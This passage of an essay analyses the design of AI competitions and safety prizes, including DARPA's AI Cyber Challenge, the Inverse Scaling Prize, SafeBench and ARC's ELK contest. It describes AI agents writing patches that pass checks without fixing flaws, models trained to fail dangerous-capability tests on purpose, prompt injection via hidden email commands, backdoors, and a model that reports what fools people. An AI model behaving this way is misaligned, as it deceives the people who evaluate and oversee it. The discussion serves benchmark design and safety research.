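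- **Gaming the scoring algorithm.** Teams could not exploit the formula without addressing flaws.
- **Using a model as a lookup table.** Teams could train their own models, but not to memorise which flaws go with which programs.
- **Guessing which code the organisers wrote.** A planted flaw sits in code that the organisers added, so a system could search for their writing style or compare the program with its public version.

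A ban on guessing is hard to enforce, and the organisers left a clue in the length of the code changes. In the challenges about a recent change, every change with a planted flaw was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system could have used length alone to decide where to spend its budget. There is no sign that any did, but organisers should remove such clues as well as forbid their use, for example by planting some flaws in long changes.

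DARPA admitted that it "cannot rule out loopholes in the design or implementation" of the scoring, and said that exploiting one would be against the "spirit of the competition". A general clause like this lets an organiser disqualify an entry for a trick that nobody foresaw. But an honest entrant may not know which tactics the clause covers, and a disqualified one can reasonably complain that no rule forbade what it did.

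Several other rules made the clause more workable. Teams could ask the organisers in advance whether a strategy was acceptable, whereas entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge had no comparable way to settle their questions about outside data. Teams also had to publish their systems as open source, which made hidden tricks risky. The organisers had to approve any custom model at least seven days before a round and be able to reproduce it. The organisers also recorded how the systems used AI models.

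But the organisers kept the right to add rules at any time, and they revised the scoring guide 20 days before the scored round opened. For disputes during a round, DARPA could let the team leaders vote on a solution, with its programme manager breaking ties. That seems fair if a server failure affects every team. It would be a poor way to decide whether to disqualify one team, since the other six would be voting on their own chances of winning millions of dollars.

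### How accuracy decided second place

The most detailed account of the results comes partly from people who competed. Zhang and several co-authors belonged to Team Atlanta, as did Taesoo Kim, who directed the study. Other co-authors came from Fuzzing Brain, Lacrosse and Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition for DARPA. Team Atlanta also helped fund the work with a gift. The scores come from the official database, so these ties matter more for the explanations of why some teams did badly. All seven teams received draft sections to check, and three confirmed them.

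| Team | Final score | Points lost to the accuracy multiplier | Patches counted | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 33.3% |

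Without the multiplier, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Losing 16.3 points moved Theori from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million.

Theori's accuracy may have been low partly because it submitted some patches for flaws it had not proved, relying on AI models to spot and fix problems by reading the code. Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse did this too, and these three teams had the lowest patch accuracy. In its account of the final, Team Atlanta says that its system could also write patches without proofs, but that the team decided not to submit them after a long debate. It credits Theori with three correct patches made this way, which it considers a remarkable result.

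According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the bad patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the teams' systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. If so, much of the penalty was for a software fault rather than a decision to gamble.

Team Atlanta used Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4 percent to estimate Theori's multiplier at 0.904, a loss of 9.6 percent. The actual loss was 7.2 percent, because the organisers calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, so a burst on one did not reduce the points from the others.

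### Whether the accuracy penalty was too mild

The penalty was large enough to change who won $3 million, but small per mistake. Theori made roughly 70 wrong submissions of all kinds and lost about a quarter of a point for each on average, while a correct patch earned up to 6 points. Even after the penalty, Theori and Trail of Bits got almost the same number of points from patches (101.6 and 100.9), though someone who had to read all the patches would have much preferred Trail of Bits' set. Theori submitted 20 good patches and 43 bad ones, compared with 19 good and five bad from Trail of Bits.

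The scoring rules penalized guessing only lightly. Suppose a system has immediately proved, fixed and bundled one flaw in a challenge, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. It suspects a second flaw, which another team has proved, and a correct patch would now be worth 4.5 points. One wrong patch would lower its score by only 0.05, so it should submit the patch if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. The system could submit ten wrong patches followed by a right one and finish with 12.2 points, slightly more than if it had stopped. A system with no points on a challenge has even less reason to avoid guessing, because a multiplier can't reduce a score of zero.

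An organiser who wants more restraint can charge a fixed number of points for each wrong patch. If a correct patch earns *V* points, a wrong one costs *c*, and the chance of being right is *p*, submitting pays when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. This means that

*p* > *c*/(*V* + *c*)

If a correct patch earns *V* = 6 points and a wrong one loses 1 point, a patch is worth submitting when it has more than a 14 percent chance of being right. A penalty of 6 points raises this threshold to 50 percent, and a penalty of 24 raises it to 80 percent. The organiser can therefore decide how confident entrants should be before they submit, and set the penalty to match.

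If we replace the multiplier with a 1-point deduction for each bad patch and keep all submissions the same, the top three finish in the same order, but Shellphish, whose 11 patches were all accurate, overtakes Fuzzing Brain for fourth place. With a 6-point deduction, Theori would lose 258 points for its 43 bad patches, more than it earned in the whole final. Theori would have behaved differently under such a rule, though, and might not have attempted the unproven patches that impressed Team Atlanta.

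Whether the penalty was too mild therefore depends on DARPA's goal. It was reasonable for a research competition meant to encourage teams to try new methods, and it still made teams cautious. All three teams that patched unproven flaws limited the number of such patches and held them back until later in the challenge. The penalty was too lenient for a tool that sends patches to busy volunteers. A safety prize for a system that people will rely on should usually penalize mistakes more heavily, especially when they could cause an accident.

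### Patches that pass every automatic check

An accuracy penalty can't discourage mistakes that the scoring system doesn't detect. Zhang and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are by giving the planted flaws to two AI agents. Neither agent had entered the competition on its own, though one was part of Team Atlanta's system. The researchers then asked security experts to read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks.

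The experts rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches (37.7 percent) and 26 of the 57 from Team Atlanta's component (45.6 percent). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without correcting its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could repeat. Others fixed the flaw in one place but left it elsewhere. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and none of the library's tests checked for this. Another introduced a new fault.

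These agents were not trying to cheat. An AI system that keeps revising a patch until it passes the tests will sometimes find one that passes without doing what the test writers wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A rule against hiding flaws covers the most blatant cases, but someone has to read the patch to apply it.

It is harder to say how many of the entrants' patches had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues write that most entrants did better than the two agents, but they support this with the official accuracy rates, which measure something different because they also count patches that failed the automatic checks. AI models have also improved at finding and repairing flaws since the final, and newer ones may write fewer such patches.

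The scoring guide allowed for human review of patches after the round. Only about 99 patches earned points in the final, few enough for experts to read every one before the organisers announced a winner. In a safety competition with thousands of entries that pass automatic checks, experts could read a random sample from each leading team and reduce that team's score in proportion to the share that fail. The organisers would then award prizes based on the adjusted scores.

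### What changed after the semifinal and the rehearsals

In the semifinal of August 2024, a team could earn points for a patch only if that team had first proved the flaw existed. This rule disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them, and it narrowed the testing of each patch. For the final, the organisers dropped the requirement and tested patches against every team's proofs.

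The organisers also rewrote the accuracy rule for the final. In the semifinal, according to DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024), the multiplier depended on the total number of mistakes a team made in the whole competition. A system that tackled more flaws was therefore likely to make more mistakes and be penalised for them, even if its accuracy was high. The final fixed this by using the share of accurate submissions on each challenge. The semifinal had also counted a second proof of the same flaw as a mistake, which would have discouraged the variations that made the final's patch tests stronger.

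Before the scored round, the seven finalists took part in three unscored rounds in April, May and June 2025. These used separate challenges and let both the teams and the organisers find faults. The first had only two challenges, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). In the second, Trail of Bits' system stopped after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with the length of a file name. The same fault in the scored round might have lost the company the $3 million it won for finishing second. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that the system found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 challenges in the third round.

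Rehearsals can also give teams false expectations. In every earlier challenge, the files used to run tests had "fuzz" somewhere in their path, so Team Atlanta configured its system not to patch files with that word in their path. A few hours before the final deadline, the team discovered that the organisers were now putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, which might have prevented the system from patching anything in them.

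The systems were still unreliable after three rehearsals. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through the final, possibly because one very large program filled up their disks. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams. That conclusion should be treated with some care because the study's leaders belonged to the team whose system kept running, but the record of points over time supports it.

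The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of which team had the best way to repair software. Reliability is worth rewarding in a tool that has to run unattended, but an organiser who mainly wants to compare methods could let a team restart a crashed system for a fixed deduction, so that one full disk does not determine the result.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend that organisers run simple baseline systems alongside the entrants. Standard techniques could solve about half the planted flaws, and a baseline would show how much each team had added. They suggest recording more of what the systems do, because the logs were designed for live monitoring and often weren't enough to explain a failure afterwards.

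Their other main recommendation is to plan for how people will use the winning systems. Theori notes that the amount a team spent within its budget did not affect its score. The winning system ran on a large cloud installation that few volunteer programmers could afford, much as the winning blend in Netflix's competition was too cumbersome for Netflix to use. The study proposes a separate track with tight resource limits. DARPA and ARPA-H instead added $1.4 million in prizes after the final for teams that get their technology into real critical software, which at least pays for the repairs the competition was meant to produce.

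## The Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench, two prizes for safety tests

DARPA's organisers wrote the tests that decided who won the AI Cyber Challenge. Organisers can also pay entrants to write tests that other people then use to judge AI systems. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this in 2022 and SafeBench from 2024 to 2025, each offering $250,000. Their judges had to decide whether a test was good before anyone had relied on it.

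### What the Inverse Scaling Prize paid for

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, the models predict better and usually improve at other tasks too. Inverse scaling occurs when models get worse at a task as they get better at prediction. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* argued that this pattern was often a sign of an alignment failure and that researchers needed more examples to study.

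An entry consisted of at least 300 test questions with their correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a graph of how several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 performed. In one question from Memo Trap, a winning task, the model has to complete the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead.

The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Reviewers considered how steadily performance fell as models got larger, how many model families showed the decline, how important and how surprising the task was, and how well the questions covered it. They also considered whether someone who rebuilt the questions from the entrant's description would get the same result. To win the grand prize, a task had to meet the highest standard on all six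 criteria, including a decline in every model family tested.

Without precautions, an entrant could have made accuracy appear to fall with model size just by choosing questions. Suppose a small model and a large one each answer half of all questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. An entrant writes 1,200 questions and finds about 300 that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. On those 300, the small model scores 100 percent and the large one zero, although neither is better at the task.

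*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the contest, describes their main defence, which was to also run the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use while choosing questions. Held-out models protect a prize for tests the way held-out questions protect a prize for systems. Entrants did see results from these models between the two rounds, but one look reveals much less than the hundreds of submissions a Kaggle entrant might make.

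An entrant could also have created a decline by marking wrong answers as correct. To prevent this, the organisers paid workers to answer at least 50 questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100 percent of the time.

### Why most of the prize money went unpaid

The contest received 99 entries over its two rounds, some of them resubmissions. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no grand or second prizes. They paid out $55,000 of the $250,000.

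McKenzie and colleagues write that many tasks showed inverse scaling but did not sufficiently demonstrate that the failure would matter in the real world. The format may be part of the reason, since a list of short text-completion questions is a poor way to demonstrate serious harm. But by withholding the larger prizes, the organizers also told other researchers that nobody had yet found a major danger of this kind.

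Even some of the winning tests had obvious weaknesses. Modus Tollens presents a short logical argument and asks whether its conclusion is correct. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a program that always prints "Yes" would get a perfect score. Most models scored near 0 or 100 percent, which McKenzie and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. The workers who checked the answers could not have noticed the problem by judging one question at a time.

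Another winner, Prompt Injection, asks a model to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying commands in them. A reader commenting on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* found that one OpenAI model gave the right response with over 99 percent probability if the last sentence began with a lower-case letter, as the earlier ones did. Changing "sentences" to "inputs" in the instruction also fixed the failure. The test exposed a real weakness, but it may have measured sensitivity to odd formatting as well as a tendency to obey planted commands.

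### How a larger model reversed the trends

In November 2022, a few weeks after the contest closed, researchers at Google began publishing results from a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about 4.5 times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. Performance still declined with size on only four of the 11 winning tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

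| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. It first sees ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match the odds, such as a bad bet that won.

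Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that looks similar. Here, the easier task is to report whether the person won. In their explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the easier one and get the answer wrong, and the largest models do the intended one. They did not test this explanation and call it speculative.

Performance on a task can recover in the largest models without the task being solved. On four of the six tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model still scored lower than the smallest. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 later did worse than every GPT-3 model.

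The result also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Adding one solved example to the prompt removed the steady decline from all four remaining tasks. On a task made of negated questions, such as what a beagle is *not* a type of, an example with written-out reasoning raised the largest model's score from 40 to 89 percent. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks, inspired partly by the prize, on which models do worse when they use more computing power to reason.

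Trends can also reverse for the worse, as on Prompt Injection, where many model families improved with size and then deteriorated. The contest's rules excluded any entry whose GPT-3 graph showed steady improvement, so a test for a danger that appeared only in models larger than GPT-3 could not have won.

A prize for a trend therefore rewards both evidence that today's larger models do worse, which the organiser can check immediately, and a forecast about models that do not exist yet. The organiser should value the two separately, and could hold back the forecast's share of the prize until the next generation of models arrives. Suppose each of the 11 winners had received $2,000 immediately and another $3,000 if the decline continued in PaLM. Four would have received the full $5,000, and the total would have been $34,000 instead of $55,000.

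With a holdback, a winner would lose money if developers used the test to fix the problem, even though that is the best outcome for a safety test. The holdback should therefore depend on results from models whose developers have not worked on that failure. PaLM met this condition because Google had trained it before the contest opened, but such models will be harder to find once a test is well known.

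### SafeBench and the separation of safety from capability

SafeBench paid for benchmarks without requiring them to show any particular trend. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences. In 2022, the centre had run a similar contest, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, which offered at least $100,000 for ideas and did not require entrants to build anything. That contest lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

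SafeBench opened in March 2024 and accepted entries until February 2025. It covered robustness to attacks and unusual situations, monitoring of models, alignment with human values, and uses of machine learning to reduce wider risks. According to *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a directory of competitions, there were six criteria:

- The benchmark clearly assesses the safety of AI systems.
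- Progress on it would be beneficial.
- It is fine-grained.
- Its measurements are easy to evaluate.
- It has an appropriate level of difficulty.
- It includes working code.

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, added that benchmarks "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". The centre wanted to encourage progress in safety without encouraging general advances in capability. If a company could win praise for safety by releasing a more intelligent model, a safety benchmark would give it another reason to build one. The announcement did not specify how the four judges should decide whether an entry met this condition.

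SafeBench drew nearly 100 entries and had eight winners, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

### Testing the winners against the criterion

Of the three first-prize winners, AgentDojo fits the criterion best. It tests AI agents that use tools to handle material from strangers, such as an email with a hidden command to send the user's files to an attacker. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, points out in *AgentDojo wins competition* that the benchmark measures both how useful an agent is and how secure it is under attack. An agent that refuses to do anything therefore cannot do well on both. A more capable model will probably complete more tasks, but researchers can see separately whether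 it resists more attacks.

BackdoorLLM also fits reasonably well. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave, like the one in Jane Street's puzzle. The benchmark covers eight attacks in seven scenarios, with more than 200 experiments. Making a model better at mathematics does not obviously remove a planted trigger, so a lower success rate for the attacks would be good evidence of a better defence. But this evidence covers only known attacks, and a developer could train a model to resist those eight while leaving it vulnerable to others.

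Cybench is harder to defend under this criterion because it measures a capability, how well a model does on 40 professional-level hacking exercises. That is useful to know before releasing a model, and the Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic and government institutes in the United States and Britain had used it. But a higher score means a more dangerous model, and if lower scores count as progress instead, a developer can make progress by training the model to fail on purpose.

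Three of the second-prize winners also measure abilities that could be dangerous. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in websites, BioLP-bench tests whether models can correct mistakes in biology lab procedures, and the Situational Awareness Dataset tests, among other things, whether a model can tell a test from real use. Together with Cybench, they received $110,000, or 44 percent of the prize money. The other two second-prize winners are closer to the stated aim. JailBreakV tests resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and Poser tests whether researchers can identify a deceptive model by examining its internal workings.

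The judges may still have chosen well, because a test that warns of a dangerous ability can prevent more harm than one that measures a minor safety property cleanly. But an organiser who wants both kinds should run separate categories, since a safer model scores higher on tests of safety properties and lower on tests of dangerous abilities. The centre also published the data and code for all the winners, so developers can train on the tests of dangerous abilities as easily as on the tests of defences.

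### How researchers measure the overlap with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quantified the criterion by calculating how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. The paper appeared while SafeBench was open, and co-author Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was a SafeBench judge.

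Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination, the capability score, captured 70.8 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

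The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²)/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table uses five capability scores from the study and two invented safety tests.

| Model | Capability score | Invented test A | Invented test B |
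|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 88 | 35 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 91 | 72 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 74 | 48 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 41 | 30 |

On test A, only the top two models swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could improve its score on this test just by training a more capable model. On test B, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low.

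The correlation with general capability was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades conversations, and 0.621 for the votes on Chatbot Arena. Many developers treat such tests as measures of alignment because they show how well a model does what people want. But the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 0.675, so the alignment tests tracked general capability about as closely as capability tests track one another. The computing power used to train a model predicted its rank on the alignment tests almost as well as its general capability did.

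An organiser could require entrants to report this correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety benchmarks. But rejecting every entry above 0.4 would be risky. If we treat the 26 models as a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.4 is consistent with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

The choice of models also affects the correlation. On Hindsight Neglect, the correlation between size and accuracy is −0.5 for the three smaller PaLM models and +0.4 once the largest is included. A test that looks independent of capability this year may correlate strongly with it next year, or the other way round, so the organiser would need to recalculate the correlation as new models appear.

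### When safety really does improve with capability

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm in the hands of malicious users. For example, an agent that understands a request is less likely to delete the wrong files. A test of such accidents should correlate with capability, and rejecting it for that reason would leave the organiser without a measure of accidents that matter to users.

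The correlation is a better guide to where prize money will make a difference. If a failure becomes rarer with every new model, companies are already reducing it for commercial reasons, and a prize would mostly pay for work they would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary AI development would.

A prize for safer systems can apply this idea by paying for safety scores above what is typical for a model's capability. Suppose models with a certain capability score average 80 on a safety test, and an entrant's model with the same capability score gets 86. The organiser would reward the extra six points. A much more capable model that scores 88, when 90 is typical for its capability, would earn nothing despite its higher safety score. This rule suits a prize for new safety methods, but it would be a bad way to choose a system for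 a hospital, where only the final level of safety matters.

It also creates a new way to cheat. An entrant could make its model do badly on the capability tests, which would lower the expected safety score and increase the reward. To prevent this, the organiser would have to measure the model's capability before the entrant modified it.

A low correlation is even weaker evidence of quality, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero, so entrants could easily pass a cutoff by adding noise. If a test's true correlation with capability is 0.7, adding enough noise to account for 70 percent of the variation in scores would reduce it to about 0.38. Running the test twice would reveal random noise, because the two sets of scores would differ, but it would not reveal a stable but irrelevant influence, such as questions about an obscure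 sport.

### Gaming a prize for tests

Judges of a prize for safety tests see each test before anyone has tried to beat it. The hypothetical test of 500 dangerous requests could easily have won such a prize, because it is easy to run and covers an important danger. A simple word filter defeated that test, but nobody had a reason to look for the filter until beating the test could win them money.

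Goodhart's law applies at two stages in a prize for safety tests. In the first, entrants design their tests to please the judges, for example by adding questions. According to the Center for AI Safety, the SafeBench judges valued large datasets with broad coverage. Size is easy to see and easy to increase, since a program can turn one question into hundreds. Winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize had between 300 and 20,897 examples, but a task's size is little evidence of whether the failure it tests for matters outside the test. In the second stage, usually after the prize money has been paid, companies adopt the winning test and train their models to do well on it.

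More detailed criteria help only with the first stage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, 2026) offers a checklist for developing sounder safety benchmarks. Judges could use it to reject careless entries, but entrants can also write their submissions to match it. No document can show how well a test will work once companies compete on it.

Before awarding the prize, an organiser could give each shortlisted test to a separate team and pay it to raise a model's score as far as possible without making the model safer. The team would probably find a shortcut like the word filter within days. The organiser could then hold back part of the prize for a year and pay it only if scores on the test still agreed with expert examination of new models. Entrants would then have a financial reason to look for shortcuts before submitting their tests.

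## The ELK prize and the AI Alignment Awards, two prizes judged by experts

SafeBench's judges could at least run the tests that entrants sent them. Many ideas for making AI safer concern systems that nobody has built yet, so experts can only judge them by argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, tried to make such judging more rigorous in a contest it ran in January and February 2022.

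### Getting a model to report what it knows

The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to accurately report information it has learned when people cannot check it. ARC illustrates this with a model that protects a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the model has to represent the trick internally to predict the picture correctly, but a guard watching the video sees nothing wrong. The guard would like to ask the model whether the diamond is still there.

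An obvious way to train the model is to reward correct answers in cases where people know the truth. Two different methods of answering would then get full marks. In what ARC calls direct translation, the model reports what it has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give the same answer when people judge the situation correctly and different answers when somebody has fooled those people, which is when the guard most needs the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this training doesn't favor either method.

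### Winning by forcing a new counterexample

Entrants proposed ways of training the model, and ARC's judges looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which a model trained that way would give clearly wrong answers even though it had the information to answer correctly. ARC had already published a list of counterexamples that defeated every strategy it had thought of. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal that survived the whole list won $5,000, even if a new counterexample showed that it did not solve the problem.

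The table matches four simple strategies with situations from ARC's list that defeat them.

| Strategy | Situation in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Favour the simplest way of answering | The model understands the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating their beliefs |
| Favour the way that needs least computation | Translation takes far more computation than imitation |
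| Check again with other sensors | Tampering has replaced everything the sensors report with a convincing simulation |
| Train on tampering that people have caught | Undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with the kind people catch |

This method gives losing entrants a specific reason, which they can dispute or learn from. It also suits newcomers. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest because entrants had to make a single move in a game, with examples of earlier moves, rather than make progress on a vast open problem. Entrants could also send ARC a rough outline to find out whether it was likely to qualify.

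Some rules limited gaming. Entrants could submit several proposals but could not collect a separate prize for each. If many people submitted the same idea, ARC could publish it with a counterexample that later entries also had to overcome. A proposal that would have won in January might therefore have lost in February.

A proposal could still meet the $5,000 bar by adding a complication only to get round the published list of counterexamples. ARC reserved its $50,000 prize for ideas that it had not already considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also warned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its discretion, so the judges still relied on their own opinions, constrained by the counterexamples.

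### What ARC's money bought

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals won money, but none won $50,000. Eight of the 25 people who entered the first round had shared $70,000.

Those results look poor if the aim was to solve ELK, which ARC was still working on afterwards. But ARC had said that a major purpose of the prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. One entrant, commenting on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, described spending a lot of time on apparent dead ends while learning the basics of modern machine learning. The number of entrants who went on to do useful research would be a better measure of success than the number of winning proposals.

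The method depends on judges who can invent counterexamples quickly, and few organisers have them. It also does little to prevent duplicated work. ARC said entrants could publish a proposal after the contest or once ARC had posted a counterexample, so until then several people could have been working on the same idea without knowing it.

### The AI Alignment Awards and the choice of judges

The AI Alignment Awards, which ran from 2022 to 2023, asked for work on two other problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. For instance, if the exit is always on the right in a game's training levels, an agent may learn to go right instead of looking for the exit. The second was corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, even when this prevents it from achieving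 its goal.

The researchers Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth judged entries as they arrived. Langosco was lead author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was lead author of a founding paper on corrigibility.

As soon as the organisers announced the panel, a machine-learning researcher who liked the idea of the contest objected that he counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among all four judges. He thought outsiders would conclude that the field had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously. Another researcher, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspect even if the decisions were fair. He thought the Inverse Scaling Prize had partly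 avoided this with more precise criteria, a larger and more varied panel, and additional reviewers from outside the panel.

The organisers replied that they had chosen some of the few people who had thought hard about the two problems. They said they had not designed the contest mainly for established researchers, and that several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans without calling them extremely weird. They agreed that precise criteria would be better, but said nobody had defined the problems well enough to write such criteria. The first critic, unconvinced, guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in his lab would react badly, and pointed out that adding judges would be easy.

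The organisers mostly defended the judges' competence, while the critics worried about how the panel looked, and both could be right. An organiser could ask specialists whether an entry addresses the problem and outside researchers whether its mathematics or experiments are sound.

### A grand prize for solving alignment

Some funders have considered much larger prizes. In a quick investigation in autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities examined a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more, up to roughly $1 billion. The main argument in favour was that it could attract brilliant people from other fields. Rethink Priorities compared it with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems, and guessed that these had drawn 7 million hours of work in about 20 years. An alignment prize one fortieth as attractive would draw 175,000 hours and add about 5 percent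 to all the AI safety research done until then. A $100 million prize would then cost about $570 per hour of work, and a $1 billion prize about $5,700.

These figures are uncertain. The 7 million hours came from multiplying an estimate for one problem by seven, and mathematicians would have spent many of those hours without a prize. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that the Millennium Prizes benefit from prestige that alignment research lacks. But the cost per hour assumes that somebody wins. If nobody does, the organiser keeps the prize money and the entrants go unpaid.

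One argument against a grand prize is that it is hard to choose the right problem. Rethink Priorities found no consensus among alignment researchers about which questions matter most, and noted that successful prizes have often been for engineering problems with a clear endpoint. One suggestion at the time was to make image-recognition systems almost perfectly resistant to attack without lowering their average performance. Organisers could test entries for this, but a solution might do little to control a much more capable system. A badly chosen question could also encourage entrants to make AI more powerful, or damage the field's reputation if the prize looked frivolous. The money could instead pay very large salaries to people who would work on alignment full time.

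Rethink Priorities proposed three checks to make before launching such a prize. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the people it is meant to attract should respond well to it, and a committed sceptic should try to find fault with it. Rethink Priorities also reported a suggestion to run several $10 million contests instead of one for $100 million, since philosophers, mathematicians and engineers would be drawn to different questions.

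Delaney describes a prize that avoids a technical specification. It would pay perhaps billions of dollars once a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that alignment was solved. Delaney does not favour it, because progress will probably come in many small steps that a single final prize would not reward. Rethink Priorities raises another concern, that outsiders may stay away if winning means only that five alignment researchers liked the entry.

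Requiring agreement makes the panel cautious but protects it less well against an entry designed to persuade. Suppose each of seven judges has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real solution and a 20 percent chance of accepting a false one. If they decide independently and must be unanimous, they will accept only about one in 78,000 false solutions, but will also reject 79 percent of real ones. But judges who trained in the same field are not independent, so a flaw that one of them misses may well get past all seven.

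In a contest like the ELK prize, an entrant who solves the problem and an entrant who works out what the judges want to hear get the same marks whenever the judges cannot tell the difference. Delaney calls the second strategy guessing the judges' passwords. Judging by counterexample offers some protection, because before awarding the prize the organiser can publish the leading proposal and pay anyone who finds a counterexample. But if nobody finds one, the proposal may still have a flaw that is hard to spot.

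### Paying in hindsight

An organiser can also wait to see which work mattered before awarding a prize. ARC did this on a small scale when it gave $11,000 to four people who had proposed ELK strategies before the contest opened. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a far larger "rolling hindsight prize" covering ten years of contributions, starting in 2027. A new jury would review each year's contributions in each of the following ten years. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most in the contribution year to make things go well, or divide the money among several projects.

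Work done in 2027 would therefore go before a new jury each year from 2028 to 2037. With ten contribution years and ten juries for each, there would be 100 awards, or $1 billion in total. Annual payments would start at $10 million in 2028, rise to $100 million in 2037, and fall back to $10 million in 2046.

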